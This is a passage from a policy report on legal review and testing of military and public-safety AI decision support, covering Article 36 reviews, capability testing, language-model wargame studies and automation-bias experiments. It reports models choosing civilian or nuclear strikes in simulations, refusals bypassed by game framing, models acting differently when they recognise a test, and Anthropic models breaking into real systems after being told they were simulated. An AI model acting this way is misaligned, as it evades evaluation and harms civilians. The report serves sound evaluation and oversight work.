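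In the UK, JSP 936 requires project staff to seek legal advice at the start of an AI project and at any relevant later stage. This includes projects for tools that only support decisions, though the advice isn't necessarily an Article 36 review. Because the UK is a party to the Protocol, its lawyers would still have to decide whether the tool is a means or method of warfare.

Two other provisions would help an assessor. The first recommends that when AI gives an operator "advice", staff identify other sources of the same information, so that they can tell how much the AI influences decisions. The second is mandatory and covers buying civilian robots and autonomous systems that contain AI. Staff must identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the system was designed for and those of military use, and test the AI for any drop in performance. If the British Army bought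 the county's drones, it would have to find out how well the detector worked through smoke or against camouflage. It would learn less about what else the detector could do, because the rule is about performance in the planned role.

The UK Ministry of Defence describes JSP 936 as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development when it was published. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, so the November 2024 version may be due for replacement.

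### The Red Cross and the UN decision

According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC argues that Article 36 covers decision support built into a weapon platform, which it considers a means of warfare, and decision support that influences how forces use weapons, which it considers a method. On this reading, an army would have to review the county's detector as a means if it fitted the detector to an armed drone, and as a method if the crew used it on a separate screen to decide where to fire. The ICRC's position protects more people than Klonowska's criteria do, but it needs a limit, because a weather forecast also influences how forces use weapons.

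New international rules are unlikely to settle the matter soon. On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons assigned a group of government experts to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will work through 2027 and 2028, and that states will then decide whether the instrument is binding. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus. The US preferred voluntary norms and Russia said existing law was enough, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument.

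The experts can build on earlier work. Under a 2023 mandate, they had been formulating elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). On 4 September they adopted a report on their latest three years of sessions (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). A week earlier, the ICRC had proposed elements for a binding instrument in a working paper (2026). After the conference, it regretted that states hadn't agreed to negotiate one immediately.

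Pure decision support appears to be outside the new mandate, which concerns lethal autonomous weapons. UN guidance uses that term only for systems that engage targets without human intervention, and a tool that only advises does not engage targets. But if the experts decided that a few seconds' approval does not amount to human intervention, some systems that ministries now call decision support would count as autonomous weapons.

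In Buchan's view, a state must conduct a new review when its obligations under international law change. If so, a binding result would also require states that accepted the new rules to repeat their reviews of systems they had already approved.

### What a legal review can establish

A competent review can establish whether a state may lawfully use a system in the circumstances the state expects, and under what conditions. For a tool that ranks targets, a reviewer might require a second source for every target or forbid using the tool in crowded cities. An auditor with access to the review could compare those conditions with what operators do.

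A review is much less useful for finding unplanned uses. Under the standard reading of Article 36, which Buchan follows, reviewers assess an item's normal or expected use, not its possible misuse. If an army reviewed the county's detector as a tool for recovering the wounded, it would not have to consider whether its crews could also use the detector to choose targets. Under Washington's bill, a civilian agency would have had to answer that sort of question. A defence ministry could ask it too, because a state may examine more than Article 36 requires.

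Later updates are a problem too, because a review covers the system as it was at the time. Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, such as turning software that defends a state's own network into software that pursues attackers into their networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia intends to keep reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their service, and the UK has said it will review a system again after any change in its use or capability. An update that let the county's detector recognise the same person across several flights would surely be material. Retraining that changed only which people it overlooked would be harder to classify, although it could matter more to a civilian standing near a target.

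States usually keep their reviews secret. This is often reasonable, since a list of a weapon's limits would help an enemy, but outsiders then can't tell how thorough a review was or whether it took place. A civilian agency should give little weight to a vendor's assurance that a product "passed legal review" in some army. It could ask the vendor which version the army reviewed, when, and for what use. A defence ministry could often confirm those three facts without disclosing what its lawyers found.

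## Testing what a system can do beyond its intended use

A capability test systematically measures what a system can do, whether or not anyone plans to use it that way. For example, an army lawyer could read every document about the county's detector and still not know whether it can keep its bounding box on somebody who is running. The simplest way to find out is to test it on a volunteer who runs.

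### Designing a capability test

The tester starts with a list of feared uses. Hazard analysis, the vendor's brochure and people who have used the product elsewhere can add to it. The tester then turns each use into a task that an observer can score. For example, the vague "could help with pursuit" becomes "keep track of one walking volunteer for ten minutes while other people cross the volunteer's path". For the county's software, the first tasks would be following a moving person, recognising the same person on a later flight, and sending a position that an autopilot accepts as a destination.

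The tester also needs the tools and help that a real user would have. For the detector, these include the manual, the vendor's support line, the export function and a technician who can write a short script. A tester who uses only the default screen will miss some of what a motivated deputy could do with the product.

Testers then run a baseline without AI to measure "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from a system. They need the baseline because people can follow a walker just by watching the video. Suppose pilots with plain video keep up with the volunteer in 12 of 20 runs, and pilots with the software do so in 18 of 20. The 18 successes show that the software can support a pursuit. It is less certain that the software makes pilots better at pursuit, because with so few runs, luck could explain the gap. If both groups had succeeded 18 times, the county would still have to list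 the capability, but refusing to buy the software would do little to prevent pursuits.

Finally, the tester should test both the whole product and the AI model inside it. The county's model only draws boxes, and the surrounding application turns them into map positions. Those positions are the most dangerous output, and a test of the model alone would miss them. The vendor may also have switched off some of the model's abilities, such as recognising vehicles, which a test of the product alone could miss.

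Vendors may also alter a model to fit their hardware. Li, Wang and colleagues tested three small models on *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of military scenarios for language models, before and after compressing them as a vendor might for use in the field. When a legal limit applied, Llama-3.2-3B complied with the law of war 31% of the time before compression and 7.5% of the time after the heaviest compression. A ministry that had seen only the first figure would have known little about the compressed version.

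### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a system can do when somebody tries hard to make it work, while a tendency is how often it does something under particular conditions. One or two successes can prove a capability, but measuring a tendency takes many runs, and the result holds only for similar conditions. The county's detector has few tendencies worth measuring because it will draw a box around anyone in view, whereas a language model may refuse a request it is able to carry out.

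In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. When Touchent presented the same decision as a move in an academic game, all nine models in the study answered. The refusals showed that some models tended not to answer the direct question, but not that they were unable to.

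Refusals can also depend more on the topic than on the danger. Li and colleagues found that the three commercial models they tested refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused equally violent scenarios set in post-Soviet Eurasia. An official who asks a chatbot one alarming question and gets a refusal therefore learns very little about what the system could do.

A public body needs to know both what a system can do and what it tends to do. The system's capabilities belong in the report the body files before buying a product. Knowing its tendencies helps the body estimate how often staff will see a harmful output in ordinary work.

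### Government testers and their guidance

The main government tester of AI models in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its agreements with AI developers let it test models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI's partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, which began in 2024, continue on updated terms.

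Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

CAISI's newer work may also appear under the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By October 2026, NIST documents referred to a center with that name, which appears to be the same body. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes a White House campaign to replace "AI" with "SI".

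The UK AI Security Institute belongs to an international network of ten members that includes the US. The network completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institute has also released an Engineering Playbook for evaluations.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is still a draft. It sets out voluntary practices for identifying, measuring and reducing risks to public safety and national security from large general-purpose models that people could use for good or harm. After more than 70 experts commented on the first version, NIST added an appendix on how to evaluate models. Digital Policy Alert's page tracking the draft, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*,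 lists no step after the consultation closed in March 2025. An agency can use the draft's methods, but a contract shouldn't cite it as a finished standard.

Two newer NIST projects may be more useful to ordinary agencies. In November 2026 NIST published a draft on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. In July it had also launched a programme that uses exclusive data to grade AI models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the programme's first phase includes public safety, which is the county's field. However, grading how well a model does a set task is different from looking for tasks that nobody planned.

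### What an ordinary agency can borrow or request

CAISI is unlikely to test a county's drone software, because its agreements are with developers of the most advanced models, not with makers of software that detects human shapes. If a product contains a large language model, though, the county can ask the vendor which version it uses and whether a government tester has examined that version. It can also ask which tasks the tester set and whether the safeguards were on during the test. A federal department might learn more by asking colleagues who take part in CAISI's evaluations.

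The vendor may not know the answers or be free to share them, and the government may not be forthcoming either. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework after agreeing to a deal over them with a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. Even a complete answer would cover only the model, leaving the vendor's own additions untested.

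A county can therefore get more from a contract that lets it run its own tests, with an access clause like the one in Washington's failed bill. It should also keep those tests from causing harm. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST and two federal security agencies give advice on AI agents that take unauthorised actions during tests. Their advice starts with technical controls, which for the county could mean disconnecting the regional command system before anyone checks whether the software can send it a position.

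### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have tested language models on military decisions many times, nearly always in simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had five models play national decision-makers who could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated significantly at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

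Drinkall adapted Rivera's design to study targeting. In each simulation, one model played six anonymous nations in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the options were strikes: five on military targets, five on sites that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as a railway station, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or refugee camp. Drinkall ran 30 simulations per model, ten in each of three regions.

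| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Strikes on shared sites per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The only statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. Drinkall also assigned each civilian or shared target a notional death toll, based on three historical attacks, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after a few turns would have missed much of this increase.

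These figures come from simulations with 252 choices each, since six nations took three actions a turn for 14 turns. Random picks from the menu would have hit civilian targets about 42 times per simulation. Even LLaMA-3.1 avoided them most of the time. But a system that rarely picks a hospital can still pick one in most simulations if it makes enough choices.

The newer studies concern nuclear weapons. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a rule that simulates accidents replaced its choice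 with a more extreme one, so the total overstates how often the models chose all-out war.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 9,514 prompts by varying the country and the wording. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In crises, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8% to 22%. The models' answers also varied too much between runs to be a good basis for advice. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

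Touchent's game reduced the crisis to a single move. The model advised a nuclear power whose opponent couldn't retaliate and whose leaders expected to win. A launch guaranteed victory, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent ran each combination of model, language and scenario 30 times.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it used nuclear weapons |
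|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country through a crisis of many turns | 17% of games without a deadline, all games with one |
| Touchent | Advise on the last move of a game that a launch would win | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |

The studies count different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. None of them measures GPT-5.2's overall tendency to recommend a nuclear strike, because the results depend too much on the task, the deadline and the available answers.

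### From a simulated choice to a real system

One reason for caution is that the models chose from a fixed menu. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression. When Jensen and colleagues reran some of their questions with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 19% of crisis answers and in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed cooperating under conditions, which the original menu hadn't allowed. A planning tool that writes its own suggestions might be more restrained than a model with a fixed menu, or it might suggest something worse.

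Real products also have their own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues say that any model in production may therefore behave differently from the models they tested, and needs a separate evaluation. An integrated system includes the links to weapons and the people who approve its suggestions, and most of these simulations had neither. If a model selects "strike hospital" from a list, testers still don't know whether its output would reach a launcher or whether an officer would accept it.

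Scoring is also difficult. Neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios, so their results don't show whether officers would have done better. Li and colleagues tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts, and legal compliance ranged from 92% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31% for the small Llama model. Three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did the scoring. They used checklists written by military lawyers, which helps, but a ministry would want people to check a sample of the scores.

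Newer models have overtaken all of these, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest. The studies are more useful as evidence that unlawful suggestions are foreseeable, so a ministry that buys a language model to suggest courses of action can't reasonably say that nobody could have predicted one.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose the regional command system adds a language model that turns drone detections into draft tasks. The county worries that a draft could send armed deputies after a missing hiker as if the hiker were a suspect. It runs 300 independent trials and sees no such draft. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the model would never produce one.

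If the true rate were 1%, each trial would have a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates would make a clean run less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound. In general, the bound is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *n* is the number of trials. For more than about 30 trials, 3/*n* gives nearly the same answer.

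| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful outputs in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | About 950 |
| 300 | 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 1 |

If the county uses the model for 10,000 similar drafts, about 100 could be harmful and still be consistent with the test results. The true number may well be zero. But to rule out a harmful-draft rate above about one in 10,000, an official would need some 30,000 trials with no harmful drafts, which few counties could afford. Removing the model's ability to address tasks to armed units would usually be cheaper.

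A single harmful draft in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound only to about 1.6%. It would matter much more for disclosure, because the county would know that the system can produce one.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but they often aren't. If the county takes 300 detections from only ten flights, the detections from each flight share the same weather, terrain and people. In the worst case the county has only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26%. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues treated each scenario, rather than each answer, as the unit of analysis.

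The calculation also assumes that real use resembles the trials. Touchent's results show how badly this assumption can fail. In the scenario where a launch was unnecessary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in 30 runs in Japanese. The table gives an upper bound of 9.5%, but that bound applies only to the Japanese prompts, and the same model launched in 40% of runs in English. Similarly, the county might test only daytime searches for hikers, while the first real harm comes at night, when a dispatcher has typed "suspect" by mistake. Attackers may also search for inputs that make the system fail, and a random sample of trials won't represent those inputs.

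Reviewers can also miss harmful drafts. If they notice only half of them, 300 trials in which they find none support an upper bound of about 2% on the rate of harmful drafts, not 1%. An update to the system can change the rate, which is one reason to retest.

### Why a failed attempt proves little

Capability tests give only a lower limit on what a system can do. If the county's tester gets the software to follow a running volunteer, the test shows that it can, but if the tester fails, the software may still be able to do it with different settings.

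A small change in a prompt's wording can greatly change how a language model behaves. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write all its analysis in English, the model's launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. These results show tendencies rather than abilities, but a tester looking for an ability has the same problem, because the first prompt they try may be far from the most effective one.

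Missing tools can also hide what a system could do. A language model without a map can't plan a route to somebody's house, but it may be able to as soon as a technician connects one. A tester may also have only a week with a product that hundreds of employees will use for years, and some of them will find functions that the tester missed.

A language model may also recognise a test, perhaps because the scenario is too tidy, and behave more cautiously than it would in use. Recognising a test can instead make it less cautious. Models answered Touchent's question once it was part of a game, and Anthropic's models broke into real systems after the company had told them they were in a simulation. The county could reduce the problem by replaying records from last year's searches, which look like ordinary work because they come from real searches. Its person-finding detector can't recognise a test,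 so a tester can rely more on its results.

### When tests exaggerate the danger

Tests can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. CAISI's testers often work without the safeguards that ordinary users would face, and they may have more skill and patience than most people who would misuse a product. A test might supply a clean list of targets that a real attacker would have to compile, or skip an approval that would stop the attack. An agency that took every such result literally could reject useful software. In the county's case, that might mean finding fewer lost hikers alive.

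This objection is correct about how likely harm is today, but it is a weaker argument against testing without safeguards, because safeguards can fail or disappear. Whether a tester should remove an obstacle depends on who else could remove it. Suppose the vendor sells the county's software with its tracking function locked, and unlocks it for customers who pay more. Testing with the function unlocked is fair, since the sheriff could pay to unlock it. Adding a military targeting feed would make the test less relevant to the county, because nobody there could obtain one.

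The county should test the software both as sold and with the lock removed, and report the two results separately. The report on the second test should state who can remove the lock and whether anyone would notice.

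## Experiments on whether human operators catch errors

Testing the county's software, with or without its lock, can't show what the search coordinator will do when the software gives the wrong location for a hiker. The coordinator's response matters because the software counts as decision support only because a person decides. If coordinators accept nearly every position the software gives, right or wrong, "decision support" is an inaccurate description of the system, regardless of where the law draws the line between support and a final decision.

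Automation bias leads operators to accept bad output, or to overlook a problem because the software raised no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads them to reject good output. For example, a coordinator who rejected every alert would have no automation bias but would fail to send help to stranded hikers.

### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025 for a little course credit. The public group consisted of respondents to a 2022 survey in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

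Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or an enemy, using the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds per aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice, and could then change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described it as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice could be right or wrong, which made eight combinations, and a ninth condition had no advice.

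The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
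| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of easier AI rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures allow for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. By either measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public, a statistically significant difference. The two groups showed almost the same level of algorithm aversion, so whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not seem to make them more willing to accept good advice.

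The aversion figures are weak evidence that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. Judging by the number of rounds, the figures seem to include people whose first answer was right and matched the AI's, so they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own answer.

The automation bias figures have the opposite problem, because they make operators look better at catching errors than they were. They count only people who switched to the AI's wrong answer, but people who were already wrong and whom the AI confirmed also let the error through. If first answers were about as accurate as during practice, 23% of the cadets' answers were already wrong when the wrong advice arrived, and the advice made another 8% wrong. The cadets would then have caught about 69% of the AI's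 errors, and the public about 34%. These estimates are rough, but an agency needs this kind of number more than a rate of automation bias.

Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" (8.5% against 4.6%), and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. Kahn and colleagues had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the tested adviser was no more reliable than the untested one. They see the result as well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were reacting, sensibly, to a description, and a vendor could get the same reaction by using those words in its marketing.

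Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task, more often male, and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for the other factors. The study therefore doesn't show that a course on AI would halve officers' mistakes.

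### Earlier experiments

The aircraft task comes from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants changed their answer after 23% of the advice they received. For AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some, where it peaked, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

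If they are right, a one-hour introduction to AI could make county staff more trusting without making them more careful. But the curve includes every change of answer, even from wrong to right, so it measures willingness to follow advice more than it measures error. Few people had much expertise, since only 25 of 9,016 answered both questions about AI knowledge correctly. The adviser that changed the most minds was a well-tested human analyst, so people don't defer only to machines.

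*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. Participants played a drone operator for 12 rounds. In each round they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

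| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision on whether to fire when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it evidently still persuaded participants. In the laboratory, it made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. Online, a talkative robot was only slightly more persuasive than one that showed its verdict in a text box.

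Part of the gap between these results and the cadets' arises because Holbrook and colleagues counted only rounds in which the robot disagreed. The difference in tasks probably matters more. Someone identifying an aircraft could look at the wings again, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a brief look, and those who felt less sure gave way to the robot more often. This is a good reason for the county to show its coordinator the video frame beside each map position, since the position alone would likewise give the coordinator nothing to check.

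### Soldiers who distrust the software

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong algorithm aversion, particularly where a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to the abstract that Bruce Schneier reposted in *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

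This study tested far more military personnel than the West Point study, came closer to real targeting, and found no automation bias. Shereshevsky rightly criticises legal scholars for assuming, without testing it, that operators act as rubber stamps. But a lower approval rate doesn't show that operators can tell which recommendations are wrong. An officer who rejected one recommendation in five at random would look sceptical and still approve 80% of the wrong ones. Detail also made people trust the software as much as an officer, which is clearly good only if the software deserved that trust.

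High stakes don't always make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions but tended to defer more to wrong AI advice, although this was a trend and not a firm result. The Australian Army's *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* concludes that some of the worry about vision AI in battle is premature and some of the optimism is unfounded.

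### Experts, time pressure and habit

Expertise helps, but perhaps less than an agency would hope. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias among experts doing realistic work than among online workers with no stake in the task. But Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

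Results on time pressure are mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Bad advice overturned a correct estimate about 7% of the time. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had more time.

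Nearly all these experiments are short. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, but a dispatcher may watch the same screen for years. The best field evidence on habit comes from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in those projects fell.

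This looks like reviewers growing careless, but the AI's code may also have improved, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. A later analysis, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, though no decline in the language of their comments. Approvals rose fairly steadily, so a supervisor waiting for a sudden jump would have missed the increase.

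### What happens to 5,000 alerts

Suppose a system issues 5,000 alerts a year, 2% of them are wrong, and operators catch 60% of the wrong ones. All three inputs are assumptions. They give 100 errors, of which 40 pass:

errors that pass = alerts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The catch rates below are also assumptions, chosen to show how much working conditions could matter.

| Assumed conditions | Assumed catch rate | Errors that pass |
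|---|---|---|
| Rested and unhurried | 60% | 40 |
| Half the alerts arrive in a rush, when operators catch 40% | 50% on average | 50 |
| Tired throughout | 30% | 70 |
| Tired and rushed | 20% | 80 |

Assuming that human reviewers catch 60% of an AI's errors is not pessimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors.

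The *EduPanel* experts also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, the operators would pass 56 wrong alerts and reject 534 alerts, of which 44 would be wrong and 490 correct. A county that looked at the number of rejections might think its coordinators were vigilant, even though most of those rejections would leave hikers unfound.

Better software may not reduce the number of errors that operators miss. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. In their own experiment, they chose at random whether advice was right or wrong, which gave participants far more practice at spotting errors than an operator gets when one alert in 50 is wrong. If an update halved that error rate to 1%, and operators relaxed and caught only 20% of errors, they would still miss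 40 errors in 5,000 alerts.

To replace these assumptions, an agency would need to measure:

- **The error rate**, by having someone independently check a random sample of alerts, including those that operators accepted.
- **The catch rate**, by planting errors in recordings of old searches, so that nobody sends armed deputies after a fictional suspect. The errors should resemble the software's real ones, since obvious mistakes would flatter the operators.
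- **The rate of wrongly rejected alerts**, from the same recordings.
- **Changes over a shift**, by recording the hour, the workload and the time spent on each alert.

Small trials give imprecise estimates. If operators caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, so operators would miss between 28 and 54 of the 100 errors. The calculation also leaves out people the software never detected, because they produce no alert. Kahn and colleagues couldn't test that kind of error either. To measure it, the county would have to ask someone to watch whole flights without the software.

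### What the remedies achieved

Training is the most popular remedy, and the cadets' results are the best evidence for it, but none of these experiments randomly assigned people to training. Skill at the task itself may also help. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with perfect practice scores changed their answers after 18% of AI advice, while those who got every practice round wrong changed theirs after more than 25%. This suggests the county could have its operators practice finding people in drone video with the software switched off.

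There is less evidence that showing uncertainty helps operators catch errors. In Holbrook's experiments, people deferred to the system despite a general warning that it can err, although there was no comparison group without the warning. The label "still in testing" made cadets more cautious but had almost no effect on the matched public group. None of these experiments showed people how uncertain a particular piece of advice was, which is what the county's confidence score is supposed to do.

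*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations of an AI system's output can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A video crop showing a walker's red jacket would probably help a coordinator more than a paragraph explaining the software's high confidence.

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on bad advice if they must decide before seeing it. This is at best a partial remedy, because participants in the aircraft and drone experiments decided first and many still changed their minds. Deciding first also takes time, which a search team in freezing weather may not have.

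Nobody tested a second reviewer in these experiments. A second person who independently caught 60% of the 40 errors that the first let through would leave only 16, but one who was misled by the same screen into the same mistakes would leave all 40. Some separation from the software therefore seems worthwhile. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food benefit cases with and without that separation. With reviewers correcting 60% of the real errors that AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 24 did so by adding ordinary review, which can find errors the AI missed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) sensibly proposes that the reviewer shouldn't be someone who benefits from approval.

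The case for making operators write down a reason rests mostly on intuition. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can take up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more committed to a first mistake. Noticing an error also doesn't always lead to action. The *EduPanel* experts agreed much less with planted errors than with correct ratings, yet changed their own ratings at similarly low rates in both cases (21% and 17%). If a coordinator must justify rejecting an alert but can accept one with a click, the form will encourage them to accept alerts they should reject. It would be better to ask for a reason when they accept, at least when the alert goes to someone armed.

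### People working alone also make mistakes

The number of errors that operators miss is a misleading measure of the software unless someone also counts the mistakes people make without it. Rosbach's pathologists did better overall with AI, even though it made some of their estimates worse. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an assistant that cited the relevant documents raised court reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by more than a quarter. Rejecting a system's correct output can also be fatal. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after their combat system had correctly identified it as civilian.

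The right comparison is therefore between people with the software and the same people without it. At the *EduPanel* rates, operators would misjudge 546 of the 5,000 alerts, counting both kinds of mistake. The software helps if they would have misjudged 750 of the same cases without it, and does harm if they would have misjudged only 400. The two kinds of mistake may also deserve different weights, since a rescue team sent to an empty hillside loses an afternoon, while an armed drone sent there could kill someone.

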